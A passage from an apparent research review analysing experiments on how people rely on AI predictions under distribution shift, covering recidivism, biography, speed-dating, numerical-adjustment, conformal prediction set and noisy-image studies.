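Agreement with wrong predictions fell in all six ICPSR groups. Liu and colleagues infer that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes on shifted cases, and that this is the main reason the gap narrowed in ICPSR. But half of those groups saw no predictions, so they could not have been recognising the AI's mistakes. Their agreement fell because their own answers differed more from the classifier's for defendants under 25. Participants who did see the predictions may have been relying on the same independent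 judgements.

The COMPAS results give even less support to the idea that people noticed the shift. Agreement fell significantly in every group that judged alone but in only one of the three that saw the predictions. Comparing counts of significant results is crude, but if seeing a prediction had alerted people to its unreliability, agreement should have fallen more often in the groups that saw predictions.

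A cleaner test would compare the fall in agreement with wrong predictions among people who saw the predictions with the fall among people who didn't. If agreement fell by 10 points in both groups, the shift had no additional effect on reliance. A fall of 15 points among those who saw the predictions, against 10 among those who didn't, would suggest that participants had become more sceptical of the AI on the shifted cases. Liu and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison for each group, but not the comparison itself.

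Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments show that seeing the AI's predictions led people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone, which is overreliance in the strict sense. On shifted cases in BIOS, all three groups with predictions gave the same wrong answers as the AI significantly more often than all three groups without. On young ICPSR defendants, all three groups with predictions did so more often than the None/None and Interactive/None groups. In COMPAS, two of the three groups with predictions did so more often than every group without.

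The biography results need a different explanation. People agreed with the AI's correct predictions more often when the biographies were short. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long biography makes readers confident enough to overrule a correct prediction, while a short one leads them to rely on the AI. This may be part of the reason, but agreement with correct predictions was also higher on short biographies in all three groups that judged without the AI, and those participants could not have been deferring to it. Short biographies may contain fewer distracting details, which would also fit the unaided group's higher accuracy on them.

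### Interactive explanations

The other half of the study tested whether people use an AI better if they can experiment with it. The static explanation coloured each of a defendant's attributes by whether it pushed the prediction towards or away from a violation, or highlighted the ten most important words in a biography. The interactive version let participants change the inputs and watch the prediction change, for example by making a defendant older with a slider or deleting a word from a biography. They could also see a sorted list of all the weights.

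The Interactive/Interactive group did not differ significantly in accuracy from Static/Static in any task, and it was no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In ICPSR it had the highest agreement with wrong predictions of all six groups, on both familiar and shifted cases. The interactive versions also took longer, with a median of 12 minutes compared with 7.

In both recidivism tasks, significantly more participants in the Interactive/Interactive group than in the Static/Static group said the AI's help during judging was useful. In COMPAS, they also found the training more useful. There was no such difference in BIOS. A designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the interactive interface for recidivism, although it did not measurably improve decisions.

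Liu and colleagues interviewed 15 university students and others recruited through campus mailing lists, who thought aloud while using the system. The interviews suggest why the explanations fell short. People tended to disagree with the AI when an explanation contradicted their intuition. One participant questioned why a violent offence counted towards "will not violate" and thought it should count against it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may behave more carefully because more is at stake, but participants found this hard to work out. An explanation that looks wrong may describe a real pattern, so disagreeing with it does not show whether a case is out-of-distribution. Some participants barely touched the controls, and one knew how they worked but not what to do with them.

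The crowdworkers also named the three attributes that had most influenced their predictions. In ICPSR, those who had used interactive explanations named age and offence type more often and prior convictions less often. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues conclude that interactive explanations may reinforce existing biases, but they call the observation preliminary and ask for more research.

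One reason for caution is that the answers are self-reports. Another is that the comparison pooled three interactive groups, two of which saw predictions while judging, against two static groups, one of which saw them, so the two sides differed in more than interactivity. Race was also among the three attributes most closely correlated with the outcome in COMPAS, as Liu and colleagues point out, so attention to it could reflect what participants learned from the model.

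The cases themselves can also draw attention to race. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, warns that random samples from the COMPAS data preserve statistical stereotypes, and that participants can form unfair views of a group from the sample alone. Its researchers changed defendants' protected characteristics to break the link between race and criminal history. Liu and colleagues used the real records, including race, and say that a deployed model should not use race or gender as inputs.

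### How the design affects the results

In ICPSR, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the ages and kept the one with the widest gap in the AI's accuracy. Then they drew five samples of 360 test cases, each with a different random seed, and kept the one in which the AI's accuracy fell furthest.

The second choice is harder to justify, because it favors samples in which the gap is large by chance. Accuracy on 180 cases varies by several points from one sample to the next, and the difference between two such samples varies by about 5 points. The widest of five independent gaps would exceed the average by about 6 points in the recidivism tasks and 5 in BIOS, where the AI's measured gap was only 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the in-distribution cases in their ICPSR sample were easier for the AI than those in the full test set, which widened the gap.

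This affects the main result less than it affects the AI's own figures. Cases that happen to be easy for the classifier tend to be easy for people too, because the two make similar mistakes. If unaided people in ICPSR agreed with 80% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a six-point exaggeration of the AI's gap would account for about 2.4 points of the 8.4-point narrowing. A similar correction in COMPAS would remove about half of the unaided group's 3.9-point narrowing.

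Half of each participant's cases were shifted, and few real workplaces would have so many. The unaided ICPSR group trailed the AI by 7.5 points on familiar cases and led it by 0.9 on shifted ones. In an even mixture, that averages to a deficit of 3.3 points, but it would be 7.1 if only one case in twenty were shifted. A person who rarely meets an unusual case also has less chance to notice that the AI handles such cases badly. But ten shifted cases in a ten-minute session leave little time to learn the difference, and the interface did not mark which cases were unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues recommend marking them, for example by telling users how similar a case is to those the model learned from.

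Unaided people also did worse on the young defendants, by 5.0 points in ICPSR and 5.5 in COMPAS, which Liu and colleagues describe as a side effect of splitting by age. The shifted recidivism cases were therefore both unfamiliar to the classifier and harder for people, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In BIOS, where the shifted cases were easier for people, the team still trailed the AI by a wide margin.

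The sharp boundary at age 25 or 26 is also artificial. In practice, cases become gradually less like the training data, and a 24-year-old is hardly different from a 25-year-old. Liu and colleagues defend a clear separation as a first step, arguing that cases very close to the training data may not be interesting to study.

The participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on decisions that judges make professionally. Liu and colleagues accept that judges might do better with the AI, but note that crowdworkers outperformed guessing, that earlier studies of the same task drew useful conclusions from them, and that judges also find these predictions difficult. These points justify using crowdworkers to compare interfaces, but not to estimate how much judges would rely on the AI. An expert could know something about young defendants that the seven attributes leave out, and a person would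 need that kind of knowledge to correct the AI.

Liu and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to more complex models. People struggled to make sense of a linear model's simple patterns, and the researchers expect deep networks to be even harder to understand.

### Later work on the same question and data

No one appears to have published a direct replication by October 2026. Some later work cites the findings without retesting them. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, cites the study's finding that teams did not outperform the AI on out-of-distribution cases.

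*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) comes closest to a reanalysis, using the same court records but other people's judgements. It takes 20,000 predictions from a 2018 paper by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 crowdworkers each judged 50 COMPAS defendants without an AI. It pairs them with those of another linear model, a logistic regression that uses only age and the number of prior adult crimes. The aim is to find a better way of combining human and AI answers, so it doesn't test what happens when a model is applied to an age group missing from its training data.

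Those 20,000 judgements could still support a partial replication. A researcher could train a classifier on defendants aged 26 and over and compare its errors with people's errors on younger defendants, using many random samples instead of one selected from five. This would show how much of the narrowing among unaided people remains, but not whether people rely less on a prediction when the cases shift, because these participants never saw any predictions.

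Evidence from newer models suggests that people still struggle to tell good advice from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model was right on only 46 of the 122 items on which it had low confidence. Participants who saw its two most likely answers became much more accurate on those 46 items, but showed no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. The researchers selected these items by the model's confidence, so they are hard but not necessarily far from its training data.

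## Experiments on whether people correct the AI more on shifted cases

In the recidivism experiments, people's decisions matched the AI's predictions less often when the defendants were young, but this was also true of people who never saw the predictions. The experiments therefore leave open whether people are warier of an AI's advice on shifted cases. One experiment found that people relied on the advice more on shifted cases. Another, on numerical predictions, found that people corrected the AI by similar amounts on familiar and shifted cases, when the amounts should have differed more.

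### Greater reliance where the AI is less accurate

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on a machine-learning model under covariate shift. Lai and colleagues write that people in this study relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate, and they call this surprising. Their one-sentence summary gives no figures and doesn't define reliance, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

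People can rely more on a weaker AI and still become more accurate. In a task with two possible answers, if people's agreement with the AI's right answers and with its wrong ones both rise by *d*, team accuracy changes by *d*(2*a* − 1), where *a* is the AI's accuracy. For example, if the AI is right on 60% of shifted cases and both rates rise by 10 points, people gain 6 right answers per 100 cases and lose 4, so their accuracy rises by 2 points. If only their agreement with wrong answers rises by 10 points, their accuracy falls by 4 points. Relying more on the AI in shifted cases therefore reduces accuracy only if the extra agreement is mainly with its wrong answers, or if the AI's accuracy has dropped below 50%.

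### How people judge a model without feedback

People may rely on an AI more when it gets worse because they often can't tell that it has. The outcome of a decision may not be known for years, and sometimes the decision prevents people from learning it. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three experiments on what people do in this position. Crowdworkers predicted whether a person at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, based on 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive that person had found the date. They first answered alone, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

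The researchers set the model's predictions by hand so they could change how often it agreed with people while keeping its accuracy fixed. They first ran a pilot in which 315 workers judged a sample of 214 dates and rated their confidence, so they knew which dates people felt sure about and what most people would answer.

In the first experiment, 301 workers judged 20 dates that people in the pilot had felt sure about, then 10 they had felt unsure about. Each worker saw one of three models, which matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 dates. All three models were right on 14 of those 20 and gave identical predictions on the last 10. Workers never learned whether any answer was correct. Any difference in reliance on the last 10 dates therefore came from how often the model had agreed with people on the first 20.

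Workers relied more on the model that had agreed with them more. Between the lowest and highest levels of agreement, the share of final answers that matched the model rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and the switch fraction rose by about half a standard deviation. Reliance rose whether the model's later predictions were right or wrong. Workers also judged the high-agreement model to be more accurate, competent and reliable, although its accuracy was the same.

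The agreeable model was also the least useful. The table gives the best possible score on the first 20 dates for someone who starts with the majority's answers and always knows when to switch to the model's.

| Model matches the majority on | Model is right on | Model and majority are both wrong on | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of dates | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 70% of dates | 14 | 3 | 17 |
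| 100% of dates | 14 | 6 | 14 |

The model that agreed least could have corrected all of the majority's confident errors, while the model that always agreed could have corrected none. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that would complement them.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 466 new workers, but told them after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. With this information, earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on workers' reliance. The accuracy figure did have a significant effect, of 0.39 standard deviations on final agreement and 0.32 on switching. Among workers whose model scored 80%, those it had agreed with more often seemed to rely on it less, though this difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt their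 own judgement when an accurate model has often disagreed with them.

This experiment resembles a distribution shift in one respect. Workers applied an accuracy figure from dates that people felt sure about to dates that they felt unsure about. On the unsure dates, the "50%" and "80%" models gave the same predictions, so they were equally accurate, yet workers relied more on the "80%" model.

In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied whether workers felt sure on the dates where the model agreed with them and on the dates where it disagreed. Workers who had felt sure when the model agreed with them relied on it less if it also disagreed with them on dates they felt sure about. For workers who had mostly been unsure when it agreed, such disagreement made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts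 something they are sure of.

The evidence here is weaker than in the other two experiments. Lu and Yin collected data from 402 workers but analysed only 308, excluding those whose first answers matched the model's on more than 8 of the 12 opening dates. They did this because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. But selecting people by what they did after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways, such as skill at the task.

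### What this predicts for shifted cases

Lu and Yin did not test a model on shifted cases, but they warn that people may overgeneralise a model's performance from one kind of case to another. Suppose a clerk has found that an aid nearly always agrees with her on easy, familiar applications. When an unusual application arrives and she is unsure, she will probably trust the aid as much as she does on the easy ones. If unusual cases also make her less sure of her own answers, she may rely on the aid more than usual, which would fit the result in *You'd Better Stop!*.

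A shift could have the opposite effect when people remain sure of their answers. If a model trained on clear photographs calls a snow-covered dog a cat, people can easily see the mistake. Noticing such mistakes should reduce people's reliance on the model, perhaps too much, because someone who has seen a few absurd errors may also reject its correct answers on cases where they are unsure.

How much warning people get also depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the model. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 60 of 100 shifted cases and the person is right on 65. If their errors are independent, their first answers match on 53 cases, and the frequent disagreement may put the person on guard. If both are wrong on the same 30 cases, their answers match on 85, and the AI will seem reliable. In the recidivism data, people and the classifier mostly gave the same answers about older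 defendants, so anyone judging the classifier by agreement would have had little reason to doubt it.

Agreement between people and a model is a good guide to the model's accuracy when people are almost always right on the cases they feel sure about and the model does equally well on other cases. A harmful shift breaks the second condition. Lu and Yin recommend tutorials explaining that models learn from data and can perform differently on different data. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, examined how similar teaching affects laypeople's reliance on models.

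### The same adjustment on every case

Many decision aids predict a number, such as expected sales or the length of a hospital stay, which people can adjust by any amount. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Kris Johnson Ferreira, Maya Balakrishnan and Jordan Tong studied these adjustments in *Warnings and Endorsements*. In their bias-adjustment framework, a person starts from the AI's prediction and corrects it for the error they expect it to contain. Since the AI may err more on outliers, which are cases unlike its training data, people should correct it more on those cases.

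Suppose an AI's predictions are exactly right on familiar cases and 20 too low on outliers. A person who knows that the AI tends to guess low, but not when, might add 10 every time, leaving her 10 too high on familiar cases and 10 too low on outliers. The researchers call this naïve adjusting. The term covers any adjustments that are too similar on the two kinds of case, even if they aren't identical.

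Whether uniform adjustment beats leaving the AI's number alone depends on how common outliers are. The table continues the example and gives the average distance from the right answer. In its last column, the person adds the AI's average error, which is 20 times the share of outliers.

| Share of outliers | AI alone | Adding 10 to every case | Adding the AI's average error to every case |
|---|---|---|---|
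| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |

When outliers are a minority, any uniform increase makes the average distance worse, because it worsens many good predictions to improve a few bad ones. But if errors are squared before averaging, which penalises large misses more heavily, adding the AI's average error to every prediction always helps a little. With 5% outliers, it reduces the mean squared error from 20 to 19. A firm that fears rare large errors might accept a small uniform adjustment, though it would gain far more from adjusting only the outliers.

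In an online experiment, the researchers compared people who saw a mix of familiar cases and outliers with people who saw only one kind. Those who saw the mix did not vary their adjustments enough, and their absolute deviation from the optimal prediction was 143% to 176% larger.

These percentages describe the distance from the best possible prediction. The distance from the actual outcome would grow by less, because outcomes also vary unpredictably. For example, if outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 around the best possible prediction, and a person's distance from that prediction grows by 150%, from 4 to 10, their typical error against the actual outcome grows by only about 10%, from about 20.4 to 22.4.

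People who saw only outliers came much closer to the optimum than people who saw a mixture, which suggests that outliers are not simply too hard for people to correct. Someone who sees only one kind of case can keep using one adjustment, but someone who sees a mixture has to recognise which kind each case is and remember a separate adjustment for each kind. By this reasoning, hospital staff might adapt better when a model is moved to an entirely new group of patients than when an unusual patient comes up once a day, though the experiment did not test this directly.

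In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced people's distance from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, an endorsement on familiar cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. The labels showed only whether a case's features lay outside or inside the training range, so people's failure to recognise outliers, or to act on what they saw, probably caused at least part of the original problem.

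### Accepting an answer and adjusting a number

Experiments that ask for a yes-or-no answer record whether people accept or reject the AI's prediction, while those that ask for a number record how far people move away from it. The same behaviour can look different under the two measures.

Suppose an aid estimates the risk that a defendant will break the terms of release, and an estimate above 50% counts as a "yes". Its estimates are right for older defendants and 20 points too low for younger ones. A person adds 10 points to every estimate.

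| Defendant | AI's estimate | Right estimate | Person's estimate | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 30% | 40% | Accepts a right "no" |
| Older | 45% | 45% | 55% | Rejects a right "no" |
| Younger | 35% | 55% | 45% | Accepts a wrong "no" |
| Younger | 45% | 65% | 55% | Rejects a wrong "no" |

The person moves every estimate by the same amount, yet her four decisions include one overreliance error and one underreliance error. She rejects half of the AI's answers in each age group. An accept-or-reject experiment would show no change in reliance, and a numerical one would show no change in adjustment. But if the AI gave more extreme estimates for the younger defendants, as an overconfident model might, adding 10 points would move fewer estimates across the 50% line. She would then seem to rely on the AI more for shifted cases, even though her adjustment had not changed.

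Accept-or-reject experiments have a similar problem, because some count final agreement and others count switches. In the next invented example, people judge 100 familiar and 100 shifted cases.

| | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matches the AI's | 80 | 60 |
| First answer differs from the AI's | 20 | 40 |
| Person then switches to the AI's answer | 5 | 16 |
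| Final agreement | 85% | 76% |
| Switches as a share of differing first answers | 25% | 40% |

Final agreement falls by 9 points on the shifted cases, but people who disagree with the AI at first become more willing to switch to its answer. Reliance on the AI therefore falls or rises depending on whether it is measured by final agreement or by switches. Liu and colleagues measured final agreement, so the greater reliance reported in *You'd Better Stop!* contradicts their recidivism results only if it also refers to final agreement. Even then, both studies could be right about their own tasks, since Liu and colleagues found that the change differed in direction between recidivism and biographies.

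The finding in *Warnings and Endorsements* that people's adjustments to outliers and familiar cases were "too similar" is compatible with either more or less reliance on the AI for outliers. It means that the adjustments differed less than they should have. People could have adjusted outliers somewhat more than familiar cases, which would count as less reliance, and still have fallen well short of the optimum.

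People can adjust the AI's predictions more on shifted cases even if they give the AI the same weight every time. Suppose the AI predicts 100 on an outlier where the right answer is 120, and a person's own estimate is also 120. If she averages the two estimates, she answers 110, an adjustment of 10. On a familiar case where both estimates are 100, she makes no adjustment. Her adjustment is larger on the outlier but only half of what it should be, because she gives the AI as much weight there as on the familiar case.

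An experiment comparing how often people switch answers on shifted and familiar cases would need to record their first answers on both kinds of case, and to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. The 2026 experiments with misleading advice and with low-confidence items cannot replace that comparison, because a model can be wrong on a familiar case and confident on a shifted one.

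## Experiments with degraded images

People who judge defendants or speed daters have little information to help them when they suspect that the AI is wrong. In degraded photographs, however, people can often recognise an object that the classifier gets wrong, so unaided people may become more accurate than the AI.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports an experiment in which five people and several classifiers identified photographs from 16 everyday categories, with and without random noise. A small amount of noise lowered people's accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%. It lowered the accuracy of two standard classifiers of the time much more, VGG-16 from 89.9% to 44.0% and GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0%. Under much heavier noise, GoogLeNet called nearly every image a bottle, which anyone working with it would have noticed. But the people and the classifiers worked separately,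 so the experiment doesn't show how accurate they would have been together.

### Conformal prediction sets

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people use an AI better on corrupted photographs if it gives them a list of possible labels instead of one. The list was a conformal prediction set, which contains the correct label with a stated probability, such as 95%. Developers construct these sets in four steps:

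1. They set aside labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each of these images, they rank the possible labels from most to least probable according to the classifier, and add up the probabilities from the top until they reach the correct label.
3. They choose a threshold that 95% of these totals do not exceed.
4. For a new image, they go down the ranked labels in the same way and stop when the total reaches the threshold. The labels up to that point form the set.

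Suppose the threshold is 85%. If the classifier gives "dog" 50%, "wolf" 30% and "fox" 10%, the set contains all three. If it gives "dog" 97%, the set contains only "dog". The set is therefore larger when the classifier is unsure. Zhang and colleagues used a version that penalises unlikely labels to keep the sets small.

The 95% is an average over many images, and it holds only if the new images come from the same population as those set aside. The threshold reflects how far down the ranking the correct label tends to be on clean images, but the correct label may be much further down on corrupted images. If blur makes the classifier give "cat" 90% for a picture of a dog, the set will contain only "cat". If blur instead spreads the probability over many labels, the set will grow and may still include "dog".

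In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label) was 96% on clean photographs, 94% in artificial fog and 72% under glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. The classifier's top prediction was right on only 29% of the images with glass blur. The sets did much better because they included more labels. For images that were hard to classify, the median set had 15 labels on clean photographs and 63 under glass blur.

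### The labelling experiment of 2024

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people online and assigned 150 to each of four displays:

- no prediction
- the classifier's top prediction and its probability
- the ten most probable labels and their probabilities
- a prediction set, in order of probability but without the figures

Each person labelled 16 photographs, four clean and 12 corrupted, by choosing from the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had a search tool for finding labels and earned 25 cents for each correct label. The classifier was a deep network trained on ImageNet that was 82.5% accurate on clean photographs in general. The next table gives average accuracy on the images in the experiment.

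| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (top prediction) | 73% | 52% |
| People with no prediction | 53% | 38% |
| People with the top prediction | 74% | 59% |
| People with the top ten | 76% | 59% |
| People with a prediction set | 73% | 63% |

The AI remained more accurate than unaided people on the corrupted images, although its lead narrowed from 20 points to 14. The task was much harder for people than sorting photographs into 16 categories, because ImageNet's labels include over a hundred breeds of dog. Zhang and colleagues also applied each corruption at its maximum strength, which lowered people's accuracy too.

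People shown the AI's top prediction were more accurate than the AI by 7 points on corrupted images, up from 1 point on uncorrupted ones. With prediction sets, the gain rose from 0 points to 11. The advantage over unaided people stayed at 21 points with the top prediction and rose from 20 to 25 with prediction sets. On average, all three groups shown predictions achieved complementary performance on corrupted images. No group in the recidivism experiments did so by a significant margin.

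### Easy and hard images

The averages combine very different results for easy and hard images. Zhang and colleagues classed an image as easy if the classifier gave the correct label a probability above about 49%, so the split largely matches whether the AI was right. Its top prediction was correct on every easy image, clean or corrupted, but on only one of the 20 hard corrupted images. Results on easy images therefore show how people respond when the AI is right, while results on hard corrupted images mostly show how they respond when it is wrong.

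The table gives people's accuracy on the corrupted images. It splits the hard images by the size of their prediction sets, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other. The accuracy of unaided people on easy images is an estimate based on their overall accuracy and their accuracy on hard images.

| Corrupted images | AI's top prediction right | No prediction | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
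|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | about 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different displays. Showing the AI's top prediction raised people's accuracy by about 50 points when the prediction was right and lowered their accuracy by 7 to 11 points when the prediction was almost always wrong. Because the assignment was random, we can conclude that overreliance caused this loss.

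The effect of showing people the top ten predictions depended on whether the correct label was among them. For hard images with smaller prediction sets, the top ten included the correct label 60% of the time, and people were 13 points more accurate than without predictions. For hard images with larger sets, the top ten included it only 20% of the time, and people were 22 points less accurate. The prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% of the images in both groups, but people who saw them found it only about half the time. On the images with larger sets, they were no more accurate than people who saw no predictions.

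Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to withhold predictions on hard shifted images that need a large set. In practice, however, users can't tell which images are hard without knowing the correct label. Set size is known in advance, but it is an unreliable guide to difficulty. Easy corrupted images with larger sets averaged 28 labels and hard ones with smaller sets averaged 30, yet the top prediction was always right for the easy group and always wrong for the hard group.

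Set size mattered more on clean images. For hard clean images with sets of about 8 labels, people with prediction sets scored 74.2%, against 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top prediction, which was about the same as with no prediction. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%. On easy clean images, people with prediction sets were right about 82% of the time and those with the top ten or the top prediction did better, but all three groups rejected some correct labels.

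### How the choice of images affected the results

Zhang and colleagues chose 80 images, half clean and half corrupted, from a much larger pool. They balanced easy and hard images and smaller and larger sets, and removed images with wrong labels or no clear subject. This let them compare the displays on every kind of image, but it also changed the distribution shift.

Corruption reduced the top prediction's accuracy less in the experiment than in the full pool. In the full pool, accuracy fell by about 40 points, from 82.5% on clean images to an average of 43% across the five corruptions. In the experiment, it fell by about 20 points, from 73% to 52%.

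The choice of images also made the prediction sets more reliable. In the experiment, the sets contained the correct label for all the easy corrupted images and 90% of the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues report that in other samples of corrupted images, the sets contained the correct label about 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses must have been on hard images, because sets for easy images almost always include the correct label. Their counts imply that about 70% of the corrupted images in the pool were hard, so the sets would have contained the correct label for about 70% of the hard images.

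That difference could remove the main benefit of the sets. On hard corrupted images, people with sets averaged 48% accuracy at 90% coverage. If they found the correct label just as often when the set contained it, 70% coverage would lower their accuracy to about 38%, the same as for people without predictions. This estimate is rough because some people would find the correct label outside the set. Zhang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether large sets would still help if coverage fell.

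Lower coverage would do more harm if people had to choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez in which this restriction made people more accurate when the model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. With glass blur, the restriction would cap accuracy at 72%.

Which display is better also depends on the proportion of corrupted images. People with prediction sets did 4 points better than people with the top prediction on corrupted images and 1 point worse on clean ones, so prediction sets would be better overall only if more than a fifth of the images were corrupted. For prediction sets to be better than the top ten predictions, more than two fifths would have to be corrupted. These thresholds are approximate because the differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates.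 *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against drawing general conclusions about prediction sets from any single experiment.

The share of people who only ever submitted labels from their display gives some evidence on whether they grew warier. It fell from 39% on clean images to 3% on corrupted ones among people shown the top prediction, from 95% to 25% among those shown the top ten, and from 90% to 48% among those shown prediction sets. But people saw 12 corrupted images and only four clean ones, so they had more chances to choose another label. If everyone had the same chance of accepting a displayed label on every image, 39% over four images would become about 6% over 12. Most of the fall in the top-prediction group may therefore be unrelated to the shift. The same calculation gives 86% for the top ten and 73% for prediction sets, so those two groups did choose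 labels outside their display more often when the images were corrupted.

Participants with access to predictions earned an average of 86 to 98 cents more than those without, but they were willing to pay $1.70 to $1.84 for access in another round.

### ImageNet-16H and classifiers trained on the noise

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, created the ImageNet-16H dataset by taking 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, oven and truck, and distorting each at four levels of phase noise. An image can be broken down into wave patterns of different widths. Phase noise shifts each pattern by a random angle, here up to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees in either direction. This breaks up edges and shapes but keeps the overall mix of patterns the same. The 16 categories and this use of phase noise come from *Generalisation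 in humans and deep neural networks* (2018).

The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. They never saw an AI's answer. Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the participants' answers with the classifiers', so the results show what a team could achieve with a good rule for combining answers, not how people use AI advice.

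*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) reports error rates on the same images. The table shows these rates converted to accuracy for the classifier VGG-19.

| Phase noise | Person | VGG-19 | Combined | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 degrees | 90.0% | 88.9% | 94.0% | +4.0 points |
| 95 degrees | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.1% | +4.7 |
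| 110 degrees | 77.0% | 84.5% | 88.4% | +3.9 |
| 125 degrees | 60.2% | 77.9% | 80.4% | +2.4 |

Combining the person and the classifier improved accuracy at every noise level, but least at the highest, where the person was far less accurate than the classifier. This is the reverse of the 2017 result, in which noise made the classifiers much less accurate than people.

The researchers started with a VGG-19 classifier trained only on clean photographs, then trained it further on 261,168 images with phase noise of up to 130 degrees. All four noise levels in the table were therefore in-distribution, and the classifier's accuracy fell because the images were harder, not because they were unfamiliar. The researchers also trained the rule for combining answers on about 5,000 answers at each noise level. A team facing a new kind of noise would have neither a classifier nor a combining rule trained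 on it.

Steyvers and colleagues gave each of five classifiers four amounts of extra training on the noisy images, from none to ten passes. Only the versions with no extra training had never seen the noise and so faced a distribution shift. They account for a quarter of the study's 320 comparisons between pairs of people and classifiers. The researchers varied the training to make the classifiers more or less accurate, and their main analysis doesn't treat the versions with no extra training as a separate test. The ImageNet-16H data behind the formal bounds of Guo and colleagues have the same limitation.

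Steyvers and colleagues estimated that the underlying judgements of a person and a classifier had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Because of this lower correlation, adding a classifier to a person could help more than adding a second person, even if the classifier was less accurate. This advantage held only when the person and the classifier had similar accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always help a person more than a second person would have.

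Confidence ratings mattered most when the images were hard to make out. At 125 degrees of noise, the full model averaged 74.8% across the five classifiers, compared with 63.6% when it used neither party's confidence and did not correct for typical mistakes in each category. At 80 degrees the difference was much smaller, 93.3% against 89.5%. The classifier's confidence contributed more than the person's, which is a weakness under a real shift, where a classifier can be confidently wrong, as with the hard corrupted images in the 2024 experiment.

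*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used ImageNet-16H to simulate a shift. Its method, which builds prediction sets from human and AI answers, was tuned on images with 80 degrees of noise, then applied to images whose noise fell from 125 degrees to 95 over the test. The human answers had already been recorded, so the experiment tests the method and cannot show how people would react.

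### People with advice on noisy images

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers let people see the AI's answers. They recruited 132 crowdworkers to sort 256 photographs into the same 16 categories, at eight levels of phase noise from 0 to 170 degrees. Each worker had AI advice on 192 photographs and none on the other 64. The advice was a grid of the categories, with darker green for those the classifier gave a higher probability. For each photograph, workers gave one answer with a confidence rating and then learned the correct category.

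Each worker saw one of three versions of VGG-19: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. All three improved people's accuracy, and the more accurate versions improved it more. Workers with the least accurate version outperformed it, and those with the other two scored close to the version they saw.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI almost optimally, because the workers came close to an ideal in which an image counts as correct if either an unaided person or the classifier gets it right. The result with the weakest version of the classifier is better evidence of good judgement than the results with the two stronger versions, because workers using it had to reject many wrong answers. Workers using the stronger versions had little to gain by overriding the classifier. If they were close to both its accuracy and the ideal,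 the ideal can't have been far above the classifier.

The classifiers had again trained on noisy images, this time at all eight noise levels, so even the most distorted images were in-distribution. The weakest version was less accurate than people, but that was its only resemblance to an AI after a harmful shift. Its errors may have been easier to predict than such an AI's, because its confidence had adapted to noisy images.

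Tejeda Lemus and colleagues attribute the good results to a combination of people's skill at recognising everyday objects, the confidence ratings, which may have made workers think harder, and the feedback after every answer. Feedback is often missing where shifts matter most, and Lu and Yin found that people without it judged a model by how often it agreed with them. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call for separate research on delayed feedback. Their design could also test distribution shift if it used classifiers that had never been trained on noisy images.

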